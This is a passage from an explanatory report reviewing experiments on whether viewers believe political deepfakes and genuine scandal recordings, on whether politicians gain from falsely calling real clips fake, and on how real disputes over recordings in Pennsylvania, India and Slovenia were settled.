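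This clip shows that a secretly recorded embarrassment can look less real to viewers than an ordinary speech. But one clip can't establish a rule, and this one may have seemed strange for reasons unrelated to scandal, such as the awkward camera angle or the murmured conversation.

The party gap did not appear for the deepfakes in this experiment. Democrats and Republicans were about equally good at spotting them, whichever politician they showed. In the Warren experiment, though, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to believe the invented scandals. One possible explanation is that people looking for fakes rely on visible flaws when they can find them and on their opinion of the politician when they can't, as with a genuine clip, which has no such flaws.

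### "She would never say that"

In *They would never say anything like this! Reasons to doubt political deepfakes* (2024), Michael Hameleers and two colleagues in Amsterdam examined why viewers doubt a video. In their experiment, 829 people watched or read either a politician's real speech or a version the researchers had altered to include radical right-wing populist claims. Participants found it hard to tell the deepfake from the real video. When they did have doubts, these were more likely to come from the speech's distance from reality than from technical glitches.

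That study used a single forged speech, so it couldn't compare believable content with unbelievable content. Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025) made that comparison with 601 Americans in July 2022, in *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?* They created three deepfakes of Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic speaker of the House of Representatives, from the same footage. In one, she calls for Republicans and Democrats to come closer together, which resembles things she has said. In another, she attacks her own party, and in the third, she praises the Republicans. A fourth group watched a genuine speech.

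The researchers didn't mention fakes at first. They asked people to write down their thoughts about the video, then sorted the answers:

| Response | Plausible deepfake | Implausible deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the video as authentic | 69.6% | 38.5% |
| Doubted that it was authentic | 7.4% | 18.7% |
| Were sure it was fake | 3.7% | 20.5% |

The remaining answers didn't address the question, often because the writer just wanted to insult Pelosi. The odds of doubting the video were about five times as high for the implausible deepfakes as for the plausible one. It made little difference whether the deepfake showed Pelosi attacking Democrats or praising Republicans.

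People also gave different reasons for doubting the implausible deepfakes than for doubting the plausible one. Of those who doubted an implausible deepfake, 47.1 percent said the views didn't match Pelosi's, compared with 5.8 percent of those who doubted the plausible one. They were also more likely to say that the video looked or sounded artificial (41.8 against 15.6 percent), even though all three deepfakes came from the same footage and participants rated their quality as similar. Strange content apparently made people look harder for flaws or feel more confident about flaws they thought they saw.

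People who doubted the plausible deepfake tended to think that Pelosi was really speaking but didn't mean what she said. One wrote that she seemed to have been "forced to make that video with a gun". Their suspicion of Pelosi led them to accept a fake video as real.

One viewer rejected an implausible deepfake of Pelosi because she "has no respect for Donald Trump or our country". This viewer disliked Pelosi and thought the video made her look too good. A loyal Democrat might have rejected the same video because it made her look like a traitor. They would disagree about whether the video was unflattering but agree that it was out of character, which seems to have been what led viewers in this experiment to doubt a video.

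In the comments the researchers quote, nobody who believed an implausible deepfake used anything like the inference from embarrassment. Nobody wrote that the speech must be real because a forger would have chosen something safer. One believer admired it as a "very strong statement of Nancy".

This also involves a different part of the likelihood ratio from the one the inference uses. People who think "no one would fake this" are considering fakes, whereas people who think "she would never say this" are considering genuine clips. People who doubted the Pelosi video happened to be right, but the same reasoning would mislead them if a careful politician really did lose control in private.

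### Danger and disgrace

Two other studies looked more directly at negative content, which isn't always out of character. Wright (2023) explains in *An error management approach to perceived fakeness of deepfakes* that the researcher Yu-Leung Ng started from the idea that people who are unsure will choose the less harmful mistake. Someone who can't identify a mushroom is better off leaving it, even if it is probably edible. Ng expected people to treat negative videos the same way, dismissing them as fake to avoid being misled.

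About 600 participants watched a genuine video and a deepfake of both Trump and Obama, and rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed with statements such as "This video is fake". The more negative they considered a video, the more likely they were to call it fake. They were more likely to trust a video, even a deepfake, when they saw its subject positively.

This fits the results for Clinton, Trump and Pelosi, but the participants rated the negativity themselves. Someone who has already decided that a video is a deepfake may call it dangerous because deepfakes are dangerous. The ratings would then result from the disbelief and could not explain it. To rule this out, Ng would have needed to randomly assign people to a mild or a harsh version of the same speech.

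In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) showed 2,085 participants fake evidence of a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal involving an innocent politician. The fake videos damaged the politician's reputation, but the text-only fakes did not.

Dan measured attitudes, emotions and voting intentions, and a fake can harm a politician even among people who doubt it. The results therefore don't show that viewers believed the videos because they were so scandalous.

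### Words, voices and faces

Groh and colleagues tested how much the words, sound and picture of a speech each help people tell whether it is fake. In their first experiment, 501 people judged 32 speeches by Trump and Joe Biden, knowing that half were fake. Each speech appeared at random in one of several forms. People who read a transcript were right 57 percent of the time, only a little better than guessing. Accuracy was 64 percent for silent video, 81 percent for audio, and 86 percent for the full video without subtitles.

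Groh and colleagues conclude that people rely more on how something is said than on what is said, whereas in the Amsterdam studies content caused more doubt than glitches did. The scripts probably explain the difference. If Groh's participants could hardly tell the fake transcripts from the real ones, the fake words must have sounded about as much like Trump and Biden as the real ones did, so viewers had to use the voice and the face. In the Pelosi experiment, by contrast, the words were the best clue.

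A later experiment used better fakes. People still recognised 83 percent of the deepfakes when an actor imitated the president's voice, but only 72 percent when the voice was computer-generated. Groh and colleagues report that the fake people found hardest to recognise showed Trump talking about his phenomenal respect for women. Like Clinton's remark about tax, it was something the politician might well have said in public, and it did him no obvious harm.

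All these participants knew they were looking for fakes. In their final experiment, Groh and colleagues asked 200 people only what came to mind. Participants expressed suspicion about 32.4 percent of the deepfake videos and 6 percent of the genuine ones. With audio alone, they expressed suspicion about 13.0 percent of the fakes and 8.6 percent of the genuine recordings. The audio result is worrying for cases like the Pikesville recording, because many alleged leaks are audio clips and most listeners aren't expecting a fake.

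Viewers say they use several kinds of clue at once. Chen and Goh (2026), in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, showed 195 young adults short clips of public figures and gave them a checklist of possible clues. When judging deepfakes, participants ticked the person's appearance 84 percent of the time, the voice 69 percent and their prior knowledge of the person or event 61 percent. (The paper presents these percentages as accuracy rates, but each equals the share of judgments in which people ticked that clue.) The checklist may have reminded them of clues they hadn't used. They correctly identified 72 percent of the fakes and 79 percent of the genuine clips.

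Flaws can also cause doubt when viewers have no prior knowledge. Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, had an unknown presenter explain how viruses work, a subject they chose partly because it was politically neutral. Viewers found the message less credible when a deepfake of the presenter delivered it, although the script was the same. But the researchers made these deepfakes in 2023, with software that produced small, low-resolution faces.

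### What happens when the flaws disappear

Newer software leaves fewer flaws to notice. *Synthetic Realities* (2026) tested 87 people on 18 genuine clips and 18 made with Google's Veo 3 and two other recent generators. The clips resembled historical footage, films or nature scenes, and participants had to call each one real or AI-generated. They were right 60 percent of the time overall. But they judged 57 percent of the videos generated from a written description to be real, compared with 64 percent of the genuine videos, so the impression that such a clip looks real is now almost no evidence that it is.

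None of those clips was political. Amacher, Banner and colleagues (2026) used political videos, but not scandalous ones, in *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*, a Utah Valley University study. They asked 632 Americans how they would vote on an invented federal housing measure, then showed them a real or deepfake video of someone arguing for or against it. Participants learned that the video might be a deepfake only after watching it, and were then asked to judge whether it was real.

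Among people in this study who watched a deepfake, 58.7 percent said it was real, 16.4 percent said it was fake and about 25 percent were unsure. TechBuzz News (2026) describes a candidate who appears to confess something damning the day before an election, and tells readers there is "roughly an 84% chance you would believe it". The study doesn't support that claim, because the 84 percent includes people who were unsure. KUER's *Think you can spot a deepfake?* (2026) correctly says that the people who didn't identify the deepfake either got it wrong or couldn't decide.

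The findings are even harder to apply to the confession in the TechBuzz example. To make the deepfakes, the researchers filmed two colleagues reading the same script and used cheap software to replace one person's face and voice with the other's. The script contained no confession, and the researchers had picked a subject that was unlikely to provoke strong feelings. Participants didn't know either colleague, so they had no reason to think the speaker would never say those things, and no party loyalty to defend.

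The study is better evidence about discernment, the ability to tell real items from fake ones. A viewer who calls every video real will be right about all the genuine ones but has no discernment. Across genuine and deepfake videos, 56.5 percent of verdicts were "real" and 19.3 percent were "deepfake". If about half the participants saw a deepfake, then roughly 54 percent of those who watched a genuine video called it real, slightly less than the 58.7 percent of deepfake viewers who did. On these figures, the participants' verdicts did not help distinguish genuine videos from deepfakes.

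This 16 percent is not directly comparable with the 86 percent in the first experiment by Groh and colleagues, so the gap does not show that people's ability to spot fakes has collapsed. Participants in that experiment knew the speakers, knew that half the speeches were fake and got feedback after each answer. The Utah participants judged one video of a stranger and could say they were unsure. Still, both the Utah study and *Synthetic Realities* suggest that ordinary viewers can no longer count on seeing or hearing what is wrong with a fake.

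The obvious follow-up experiment would show viewers scandalous clips of real politicians made with the best current software, but it is hard to run. *CivicBench* (2026), a collection of videos for testing detection software, notes that commercial services block many requests for videos of real politicians, so it uses open models and invented politicians instead. A forger can still swap a politician's face onto real footage, as the Utah researchers did with their colleagues' faces, but the main evidence on how viewers judge scandalous clips of people they know still dates from 2020 to 2023.

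Those results may understate how much content matters now. A viewer who finds nothing wrong with the picture or the voice can judge a clip only by its source and what the politician says in it.

### Loyalty or prior knowledge?

A Democrat might reject a genuine, embarrassing clip of Obama for either of two reasons. They may not want it to be true and so look for a reason to dismiss it, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Or they may reasonably infer from what they know of Obama that he is too careful to say such a thing. Lucas favours the first explanation. The paper on the Pelosi experiment puts more weight on what viewers know about a politician.

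Lucas has a good point about the genuine clips. Outlets on both the left and the right had covered them, so a viewer relying only on prior knowledge should have remembered at least some, and it is hard to see why Republicans would remember Obama's mistake so much better than Democrats did. But people also remember what their own side talks about. A Republican may have heard about the Obama clip dozens of times and a Democrat only once, in which case the gap reflects different knowledge, not bad reasoning.

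Nieman Lab suggests that some viewers called a clip fake to object to it, even though they believed it was real. A Democrat may have known that Trump did urge caution about COVID-19 but called the clip fake because they thought it gave a misleading picture of his record. This would make party differences in surveys look larger than the differences in what people believe.

The Pelosi experiment is some evidence for the prior-knowledge explanation. Hameleers and colleagues found no clear difference between the parties in recognising the deepfakes, even though Republicans who wanted to think badly of Democrats had a motive to believe a video of Pelosi attacking her own party. They also judged that only 4.1 percent of all responses rejected the video out of dislike for Pelosi or her views, compared with 36.2 percent that gave reasons about accuracy.

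Both results are weaker than they look. The comparison between parties combined all three deepfakes, and the estimate was so imprecise that even a large difference could have gone undetected. People also seldom admit to bias, and a comment like "She would never say that" can sound like a judgment about accuracy even when the person writing it just doesn't want to believe the clip.

A better test would use clips for which the two explanations predict different things. The Obama clip can't separate them, because it was both unwelcome and surprising to Democrats. The COVID-19 clip has the same problem, since Democrats neither expected Trump to say such things nor wanted to give him credit for them. Suppose instead that a senator is famous for his temper, and researchers show two clips to voters from his own party:

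| Clip | If loyalty matters more | If prior knowledge matters more |
|---|---|---|
| The senator screams at an assistant (damaging but in character) | They doubt it | They believe it |
| The senator patiently comforts a rude heckler (flattering but out of character) | They believe it | They doubt it |

Researchers would have to ask viewers beforehand how likely they thought each kind of behaviour was, because loyal voters may not accept that the senator has a temper. They could also pay people for correct answers. If this shrank the gap between the parties, some viewers must have been giving answers they didn't quite believe, out of loyalty or to make a point. Barari and colleagues tried reminding people to think about accuracy, but this reduced the effects of deepfakes only slightly and only some of the time.

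Both explanations are probably partly right. Prior knowledge seems enough to explain why people doubted that Trump had resigned or that Pelosi had turned on her party, but it is less convincing as a full explanation for the 30-point gap over a real recording of Obama.

### Friends, enemies and the missing comparison

None of these studies tested the inference from embarrassment directly. A direct test would vary both how unflattering a clip is and whether it comes from a friend or an enemy of the person it shows. Hameleers and colleagues varied what Pelosi said but not who had supplied the video. Barari and colleagues varied the politician and the viewer's party, which is different from varying the source, since a Republican viewer can watch a clip that Democrats released.

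People who used the inference well would find an unflattering clip of a senator more believable than a flattering one when the senator's own office released it, but not when a rival did. Careless use of the inference would make the unflattering clip more believable in both cases.

The existing results suggest a third possibility, that many viewers would find the unflattering clip less believable no matter who released it, because they can't imagine the senator behaving that way. If so, they would be too suspicious of embarrassing clips released by the senator's own side, the only kind that deserve extra trust.

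## Does it help a politician to call a real recording fake?

Viewers sometimes reject a genuine clip without prompting, as most Democrats did with the recording of Barack Obama, who never called it fake. A politician who falsely calls a clip a deepfake is trying to create that doubt and gain from it, a benefit known as the liar's dividend.

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) tested whether calling a real recording fake helps a politician. They ran five experiments with a total of 15,287 Americans between February 2021 and November 2022.

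### Two ways to deny a scandal

Each participant learned about a real scandal in which a former politician had made offensive or embarrassing remarks, mostly about race, gender or identity. According to *Supporting Material for “The Liar’s Dividend”*, the politicians were the Democrats Jesse Jackson and John Murtha and the Republicans Todd Akin and Tim James. Some participants watched a clip of about ten seconds, and others read a transcript. The researchers cropped out the news banners so that nobody could judge a clip by the channel that aired it.

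Some participants then read one of two replies that the researchers had written for the politician. In one, he argued that "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there", as Williamson quotes it in *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*. In the other, he said that "my opponents would say anything to hurt me" and that his supporters knew who was on their side. A comparison group saw no reply.

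Saying that nothing can be trusted attacks the means premise of the inference from embarrassment, while blaming opponents attacks the motive premise.

Finally, participants said whether they would support the politician, defend him, vote for him or give him money. The researchers combined the answers into a single measure of support.

### Denials worked against text but seldom against video

Two of the experiments, the second an exact repeat of the first, compared text with video. The table shows how much each denial raised support compared with silence, in standard deviations:

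| Scandal | "Nothing can be trusted" | "My opponents made this up" |
|---|---|---|
| Text, February 2021 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Text, November 2022 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Video, February 2021 | No clear gain | No clear gain |
| Video, November 2022 | No clear gain | 0.14 |

In pooled data from all four experiments that compared denial with silence after a text report, a politician's claim that nothing can be trusted raised support by 0.17 standard deviations, and blaming opponents raised it by 0.21. Political psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 medium-sized. In the February 2021 experiment, about 44 percent of people who read only the story said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who also read a denial.

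A politician caught on video mostly gained nothing by calling the video a deepfake. The exception came just after the 2022 midterm elections, when blaming opponents seemed to work. Schiff and colleagues suggest that the elections may have made people more partisan. They also note that people had become more familiar with deepfakes. The share of participants who had not heard of them fell from 22 percent in 2021 to 8 percent in late 2022.

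Greater familiarity doesn't explain the pattern very well, because it should have helped the politician who said that nothing can be trusted at least as much as the one who blamed opponents. The difference between the two replies may also be partly due to chance. On a slightly different measure of support that left out donations, blaming opponents after a video raised support by 0.15 standard deviations, and saying that nothing can be trusted raised it by 0.06. The margin of error on the smaller figure is wide enough that the true gain could be about 0.15 as well.

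The text and video tests also differed in the politician's denial, as well as the medium. He only had to say that a text report was false, but he had to say that a video was a deepfake, which means that somebody deliberately made a fake of him. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that this is a bigger claim and may have been harder to believe for that reason alone.

Everyone in the experiments had heard about the scandal, so the results show how much support a denial recovers compared with silence, but not what share of the lost support that is.

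### Which voters came back

Schiff and colleagues expected blaming opponents to work mainly on the politician's own party. It did work best there, with a gain of 0.28 standard deviations after text reports, but there was also a gain of 0.17 among supporters of the other party.

That sounds as though a denial can win over opponents, but the full breakdown of answers in the supporting material gives a different impression. These are the shares of people in the November 2022 repeat who read about the scandal and said they would support the politician:

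| Voters | No reply | "Nothing can be trusted" | "My opponents made this up" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician's own party | 23% | 40% | 36% |
| Independents | 11% | 13% | 14% |
| Other party | 3% | 6% | 4% |

Most of the change in the other party was from strong to milder opposition. The share who strongly opposed the politician fell from 72 percent to 55 percent when he said that nothing can be trusted, and to 59 percent when he blamed his rivals. Independents mostly moved from opposition to neutrality. A denial might persuade some of these people to stay home on election day, but the new supporters came largely from the politician's own side.

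### Did people stop believing the story?

The evidence is mixed on whether these gains occurred because people believed the denial and so stopped believing the scandal. In three of the experiments, the denials had no clear effect on whether people said they believed the story.

Schiff and colleagues came to suspect that their question was ambiguous, since someone who agrees that "the story about the politician is true" might mean the scandal or the politician's account of it. In their last experiment they asked instead whether the politician "really said" the offensive words. This time 44 percent of those who saw no reply believed he had, compared with 36 percent of those told that nothing can be trusted and 35 percent of those told that opponents were to blame. More people also said they were unsure.

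The clearer question deserves more weight, but an eight- or nine-point fall in belief may not explain the whole gain in support. Some people may have liked a politician who fought back, or who shared their distrust of journalists. Others may have wanted to keep supporting him and welcomed an excuse. In one of the 2021 experiments, accepting the denial was almost unrelated to believing the scandal. Either the questions confused people, or many did not notice that their two answers should be consistent.

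The denials did not reduce trust in the media compared with silence. But only 23 to 33 percent of participants who saw no denial said they trusted the media, so there was little trust to lose. A single denial is also a weak test of how years of denials might affect trust.

### Is this dividend new?

Politicians denied scandals long before deepfakes. To test whether talk of misinformation helps them more than simply denying the story, Schiff and colleagues gave 2,996 people a text report of a scandal, followed by one of three replies from the politician: a claim that nothing can be trusted, a plain denial or an apology.

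Politicians who said that nothing can be trusted received 0.10 standard deviations more support than those who apologised, but only 0.06 more than those who simply denied the remark, a difference small enough to be chance. Much of the "dividend" may therefore be the old advantage of denial.

Schiff and colleagues also point out that plain denials may work better now because people already know about fakes. Their experiment can't rule this out, since all their participants lived in a world with plenty of fake news. But if a plain denial does nearly as well, a politician gains little by mentioning deepfakes.

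Another experiment tested whether a fact-check could counter the politician's denial. Some participants read the denial and then a statement, supposedly from a non-partisan fact-checking organisation, that he "did make the comments as originally reported". The denial alone raised support by 0.08 standard deviations, but this gain disappeared when the fact-check followed it.

This is encouraging but not strong evidence, because the gain of 0.08 was barely distinguishable from zero, so the fact-check had little to remove. The politician in the study also didn't reply to the fact-check, as a real one could. And readers may never look for a fact-check. When the researchers offered links about spotting fake news and deepfakes at the end, fewer than 2 percent of participants clicked them.

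### A German experiment with a different result

In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel thought it was too early to conclude that denials fail against video. In early 2024 they tested a German sample of 182 people, most of them students.

Participants watched a genuine speech by one of two American state legislators, the Republican speaker of the Texas House or a Democratic representative in Connecticut. Both legislators slurred their words and paused. The researchers told participants to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the legislator was drunk. They then read a reply, written by the researchers, in which the legislator either called the video a deepfake or apologised.

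They rated the legislator's leadership ability from 1 to 7. They also rated whether the video was technically manipulated, where 1 meant that it was not, 4 meant undecided and 7 meant that it was:

| Average rating | After deepfake claim | After apology |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership, Texas clip | 4.39 | 2.97 |
| Leadership, Connecticut clip | 4.07 | 3.01 |
| Manipulation, Texas clip | 5.21 | 4.09 |
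| Manipulation, Connecticut clip | 4.12 | 3.32 |

The leadership gap is about one standard deviation, far larger than any effect Schiff and colleagues found. It appeared for both a Republican man and a Democratic woman, so it doesn't depend on one unusual clip. Trust in the media was about the same after the deepfake claim as after the apology. But in the American experiment that compared a denial with an apology, trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower among people told that nothing can be trusted.

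The ratings for manipulation are less dramatic. People who heard the claim that the Connecticut clip was a deepfake ended up undecided about whether it had been manipulated. Oddly, people who saw the Texas clip were also undecided, even after reading an apology in which the speaker admitted that the video was real. Perhaps slurred speech sounds like a slowed-down recording.

### The price of an apology

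The two sets of results are hard to compare, mainly because Grohmann and colleagues had no group that saw the video without hearing from the legislator. They compared a lie with a confession, whereas Schiff and colleagues' video tests compared a lie with silence.

An apology for being drunk at work is a statement against interest, and it rules out innocent explanations for the slurring, such as illness or exhaustion. The gap of about 1.2 points could therefore combine the benefit of the lie with the harm of the confession, and the experiment can't separate the two. If a legislator who stayed silent would have scored 4.0, the lie raised the score by only about 0.2 points and the apology lowered it by about 1.0. If a silent legislator would have scored 3.0, the lie accounts for the whole 1.2.

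In Grohmann and colleagues' statistical model, the belief that the video was manipulated accounted for 0.20 points of the 1.22-point gap, or about a sixth. They present this belief as the mechanism behind the dividend, but it leaves most of the gap unexplained. That would be expected if much of the gap came from harm done by the apology, although a single question about manipulation may also have missed some of the doubt.

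The American results are a reason for caution about this explanation. After text reports, saying that nothing can be trusted beat silence by 0.17 standard deviations and beat an apology by 0.10. These figures come from different groups of people, but they don't suggest that apologising was worse than keeping quiet. If the harm done by confessing explains the German result, an apology for drunkenness must harm a politician much more than an apology for an offensive remark. This is plausible, because a politician who admits to being drunk in the legislature has confirmed a fact about their fitness for the job, while one who regrets an insult may seem to have learned something. Participants were also rating leadership ability, the quality that drunkenness calls most directly into question.

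Other differences probably matter too. The German participants had never heard of the legislators, so they could judge only from a short clip and a short statement. About half of Schiff and colleagues' videos were somewhat familiar to their participants, and people tend to believe what they have seen before. An American who remembers a scandal from the news also has good reason to reject a claim that it was fake.

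The later date may also have helped, since deepfakes were much better and more widely discussed in 2024 than in 2022. In a 2024 Brookings article, Schiff and colleagues suggested that false deepfake claims might begin to work as awareness grew. But the two experiments differ in too many other ways to tell how much of the gap is due to timing.

Researchers could settle much of this by showing the same real video to four groups and giving each group a different response from the politician: silence, a plain denial, a claim that the video is a deepfake, or an apology. Comparing the deepfake claim with silence would show whether the lie helps the politician. Comparing it with an apology would show how strong the temptation to lie is when reporters are pressing for an answer and the politician may not be able to stay silent.

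### When the doubt comes from someone else

A politician who calls a recording fake has an obvious interest in the matter. People might be more receptive to the same claim if it came from somebody who seemed neutral.

Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, tested this with a general warning that computer scientists were increasingly worried about deepfakes, which could make people appear to say things they had never said. The warning did not say that the video below it was fake.

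In the first experiment, nearly 1,400 Americans watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the genuine footage and half saw a deepfake of it. The warning made people more suspicious of both videos but no better at telling them apart. It made those who saw the deepfake more inclined to call it fake, by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, but it had at least as large an effect on those who saw the genuine footage (0.73 points).

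The other experiment used real footage from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. The researchers included only the 1,925 people who knew his party, since the statement would surprise them most. The warning raised the share who agreed that the video was a deepfake from 24.2 to 34.6 percent. It also reduced by 14.1 percentage points the share who said Romney had ever supported access to abortion.

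Schiff and colleagues found that a politician gained no support from a similar message after a video, while Ternovski and colleagues measured whether people thought the video was fake. The warning in the Ternovski study also appeared before the video and didn't come from anyone with something to hide. These differences may explain why the results seem to conflict. A politician might benefit more from news coverage about deepfakes in general than from raising the subject in his own defence.

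The warning's position probably exaggerated its effect, because it stood directly above the video and a reader could reasonably assume it was prompted by that video. A report about deepfakes heard on Monday may cast much less doubt on a clip that appears on Thursday. Ternovski and colleagues did not test how long the effect lasts, and they warn against assuming that all information about deepfakes does the same harm.

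Other kinds of information seem to work better. A researcher writing in The Conway Daily Sun reports that written information and interactive games improved people's ability to spot political deepfakes. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*, Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues (2024) showed 204 people videos of Joe Biden correctly labelled as real or fake, and later tested whether they remembered which were which. Participants correctly identified 93.8 percent of the fakes and 84.2 percent of the real videos. So the labels helped, though people were more likely to forget that a video was real than that it was fake.

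### A false label from a fake fact-checker

A label is useful only if the person applying it is honest. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, showed 788 Dutch people a genuine video of Frans Timmermans, a senior European Union politician, arguing for the EU's climate plan. Some then read an invented fact-check that either said the video contained inaccurate claims or called it a deepfake and accused the climate lobby of manipulating it.

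Both accusations made the real video less credible, by similar amounts. In a pretest with 108 people, the video's credibility scored 4.37 out of 7 without a fact-check, 3.84 with the accusation of inaccuracy and 3.78 with the accusation of deepfakery. People found the deepfake accusation less believable than the milder one, yet it lowered the video's credibility about as much. An accusation can apparently damage a real video even when people doubt the accusation, much as a deepfake can damage a politician.

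The damage lasted at least three days. It also occurred when people read the fact-check three days after watching the video, so an accuser doesn't have to respond immediately. But support for the climate plan did not change, presumably because people had reasons for their opinion of it other than Timmermans's speech.

These results have limitations. Two groups who had seen the same material in the first round gave the video noticeably different ratings, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The speech was also not embarrassing, and the false label served someone who wanted to discredit Timmermans, not a politician trying to escape blame. But a politician's allies could use the same tactic by publishing a "fact-check" of a damaging recording for him to cite.

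The label had its strongest effect on people who thought climate change was urgent, and so were most likely to agree with Timmermans. Hameleers and Marquart had expected the opposite. They suggest that people who care about an issue may be more willing to accept corrections, while those who distrusted the speech from the start had less trust to lose. This counts against the idea that people accept a claim that a recording is a deepfake only when it suits them.

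### When does a video still outweigh a denial?

In theory, a denial should become more credible as fakes become more common. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) quantifies this by defining the liar's dividend as the chance that a recording is fake, given that it has passed a test for fakes but has no digital signature to prove its origin.

Suppose a detector catches 80 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine recordings. If 100 of 1,000 unsigned recordings are fake, 20 fakes and 855 genuine recordings pass, so the dividend, meaning the share of passing recordings that are fake, is about 2 percent. If 500 are fake, 100 fakes and 475 genuine recordings pass, and the dividend rises to about 17 percent. A careful viewer would then have some reason to doubt a real recording even before a guilty politician denied it.

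This describes how much doubt is reasonable before anyone issues a denial. The experiments measure how people respond to one, and they suggest that politics matters as much as the calculation of reasonable doubt. In the American experiments, support for the politician sometimes rose without a clear fall in belief that the recording was real, and the only reply that worked against video was an attack on opponents.

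Evidence from outside the United States and Europe is thin. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines comments on an audio clip from March 2024 in which Sudan's army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, supposedly ordered an attack on civilians. Fact-checkers found that the clip was AI-generated. Most commenters distrusted it, but only 10.3 percent of comments mentioned AI. Commenters judged the clip mainly by who had posted it and by their own political views. The study does not test the liar's dividend, because the clip was fake and the commenters were not a random sample. Still, it suggests that a politician who denies a recording may do better by discussing who released it than by discussing the technology.

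The best evidence suggests that in 2021 and 2022 a damaging video still outweighed a well-known US politician's claim that it was a deepfake, except perhaps when the politician blamed opponents soon after an election. The denial may work better for an obscure politician, since viewers know nothing that would contradict it, but the German experiment can't show how much better. If the results for text scandals also hold for video, supporters are the most likely to return to either kind of politician.

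Schiff and colleagues tested text and video but not audio alone, the form in which many secret recordings leak. Listeners have no face or setting to check, so they may more easily believe a claim that a recording was faked. The American video tests also predate software that can produce realistic video from a written description.

These experiments also didn't vary who had released the recording. A politician can reasonably say "My opponents made this up" about a clip that a rival's staff gave to a reporter, but saying it would be absurd if the politician's own office had posted the clip. If viewers notice the difference, the denial should be least convincing for recordings released by the politician's own side, which are also the ones where embarrassing content is the best evidence of authenticity.

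Schiff and colleagues add that if people disbelieve a guilty politician who calls a real video fake, they may also disbelieve an innocent one who truthfully calls a video a deepfake. The principal of Pikesville High School met this disbelief when many people dismissed as an excuse his side's claim that the recording was made with AI. A public that always trusted recordings over denials would eliminate the liar's dividend, but it could not clear someone like him until other evidence turned up.

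## How have disputes over unflattering recordings been settled?

The evidence that cleared the Pikesville principal came largely from an email account and a phone. In other disputes, too, arguments about what someone would or wouldn't say have seldom settled whether a recording was genuine. Forensic tests of the file have helped more, but some have been inconclusive.

### A genuine video that police called a deepfake

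In July 2020, someone using an anonymous number sent a video to a 17-year-old cheerleader in Pennsylvania and to her coach. It appeared to show the girl vaping at a sleepover, for which she could have lost her place on the squad. She said the video was fake. In March 2021 the district attorney, Matthew Weintraub, said that Raffaela Spone, a teammate's mother, had used AI to fabricate compromising images of her daughter's rivals.

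Police had good evidence that Spone sent the messages. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bucks County woman heading to trial for cyber harassment* (2021), they traced the number to an anonymous texting app and then to an internet address at Spone's home, and evidence from her phone confirmed this. But none of it showed who made the video. Gizmodo reports that the officer who decided the video was a deepfake said he had relied on his "naked eye" and later testified that he had no training in spotting fakes.

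Spone's apparent motive made the accusation plausible, but someone who wants to embarrass a teenager can also pass on a genuine video, which takes less work than faking one.

Deepfake specialists soon doubted the police account. Henry Ajder pointed out that the vape pen, the girl's hand and the smoke all passed in front of her face, which would have been very hard to fake. This was a good argument in 2021, but it depends on the technical difficulty of faking the video, so it would be much weaker today, when software can generate a whole scene. At a hearing in May 2021, prosecutors conceded that they could not confirm the video was false.

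The best evidence came from another girl at the sleepover, who swore in a 2023 affidavit that she had watched a friend film the video. Her statement helped Spone, who was not neutral because she was suing Weintraub and others for defamation. But it matched the experts' view, and nobody had produced evidence of a forgery.

A jury convicted Spone of harassment in 2022 for sending the messages. A federal appeals court affirmed in part a ruling that dismissed her own lawsuit, according to Law360's *3rd Circuit Says Lower Court Didn’t Err In Dismissing Deepfake Suit* (2025).

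### Two clips of an Indian minister

In April 2023 K. Annamalai, who led the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, released a noisy 26-second recording. In it, the state's finance minister, Palanivel Thiagarajan, seemed to accuse members of his own party of illegally amassing $3.6 billion. Three days after Thiagarajan publicly denied it, Annamalai released a clearer 56-second clip, in which the minister seemed to disparage his party and praise the BJP.

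Thiagarajan called the first clip "machine-generated" and said that nobody should trust audio "without an attributable source". He also suggested a motive for faking the clips, saying that a "blackmail gang" wanted to divide his party. His suspicion was reasonable, but the BJP would benefit from a split whether the clips were real or fake.

Rest of World's *An Indian politician says scandalous audio clips are AI deepfakes* (2023) describes how three teams of analysts tested both recordings:

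| Team | First clip | Second clip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMedia | Inconclusive | Authentic |
| University of Naples Federico II | Matched his voice at first, then less closely | Authentic |
| Reality Defender | "Very likely fake" | Likely authentic |

The Naples team compared the clips with 50 minutes of Thiagarajan's public speeches. It warned that noise might explain why the first clip stopped matching the speeches. Reality Defender noticed that several words in that clip were lost, as if voice-conversion software had failed to pronounce them. In the second clip, it found the broken sentences and filler words of ordinary conversation.

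The three teams' agreement is strong evidence that the second clip was real, but part of the case depended on what software could do in 2023. DeepMedia's chief executive said no system at the time could easily produce English with a southern Indian accent at that quality.

The first clip's authenticity remained unresolved. The second clip gives some reason to believe the first, because it suggests that Annamalai had access to genuine recordings of the minister. But leakers can use genuine material to make a fake more credible, as the people who altered David Satter's stolen emails did.

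### Covert recordings before an election

A larger dispute began in Slovenia in 2026, when covert recordings started to appear on a website called anti-corruption2026.com ten days before the March election. Some Slovenians said the recordings proved corruption among the people in power, while others said AI had produced them.

A forensic institute of Germany's federal criminal police examined 27 of the videos, but its findings supported neither side. Mladina's *Rezano, lepljeno, očiščeno* ("Cut, glued, cleaned", 2026) reports that someone had processed every file, distorted the voices and erased the traces of origin.

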